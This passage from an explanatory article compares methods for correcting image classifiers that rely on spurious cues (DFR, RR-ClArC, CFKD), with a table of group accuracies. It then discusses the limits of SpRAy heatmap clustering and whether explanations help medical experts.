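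The networks were then corrected, and the table gives the average accuracy across groups on new images for three of the five methods tested. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. RR-ClArC finds the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the cue and penalises the network for responding to it. Both need labels showing which images contain the cue, so the table gives their results first with the true labels and then with the labels from SpRAy. CFKD doesn't need these labels. It has a teacher judge whether the automatic edits described above changed the true class, and adds the misleading edits to the training data with their original class.

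| Images | Uncorrected | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1, 52.1 | 79.6, 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9, 68.8 | 92.4, 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5, 54.0 | 68.7, 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8, 77.5 | 75.1, 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7, 76.1 | 79.8, 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest group average in six of the nine dataset versions when the other methods used true labels. However, Bender and colleagues had developed CFKD in earlier work. Its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, also gave it information the other methods lacked. CFKD did not improve the network for the asymmetric tissue images.

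Correction usually helped less with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, and on the follicles SpRAy's labels made RR-ClArC less accurate than the uncorrected network. The accuracies are also noisy. On the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC was 7.2 points more accurate with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mainly to the validation data, which contained only two images from each small group. A difference of a few points is therefore little evidence that one method is better than another.

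The study was designed to make detection hard. Every face had a watermark of some strength, whereas a copyright tag is either present or absent, and there were very few exceptions to learn from. SpRAy may still work better on large collections with a distinct cue, but the results show that finding no suspicious group of heatmaps is weak evidence that a network has learned the right feature.

### What people learn from heatmaps

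None of these tests measures whether people understand a network better after seeing its heatmaps. To find out, an experimenter could show heatmaps to one of two groups and ask both to predict the network's decisions on new images. Asking experts whether a heatmap looks plausible is less informative. A pathologist may approve of a heatmap because it marks the region she would have examined, and then wrongly expect the network to handle an unusual slide as she would.

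Heatmaps that are easy to read are not always the most useful for finding faults. In Delzer and Bender's work with the face images, clear heatmaps did not necessarily lead to useful groups. With the squares, heatmaps that looked worse often separated the groups very well. Their usefulness seemed to depend on whether the pattern was consistent within a group and different between groups, which is hard to judge from one heatmap at a time.

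Medical experts disagree about how much explanations matter. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only recommended. They also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanation methods often give false hope for decisions about individual patients. Innani and colleagues think explanations are not always necessary but contribute strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high.
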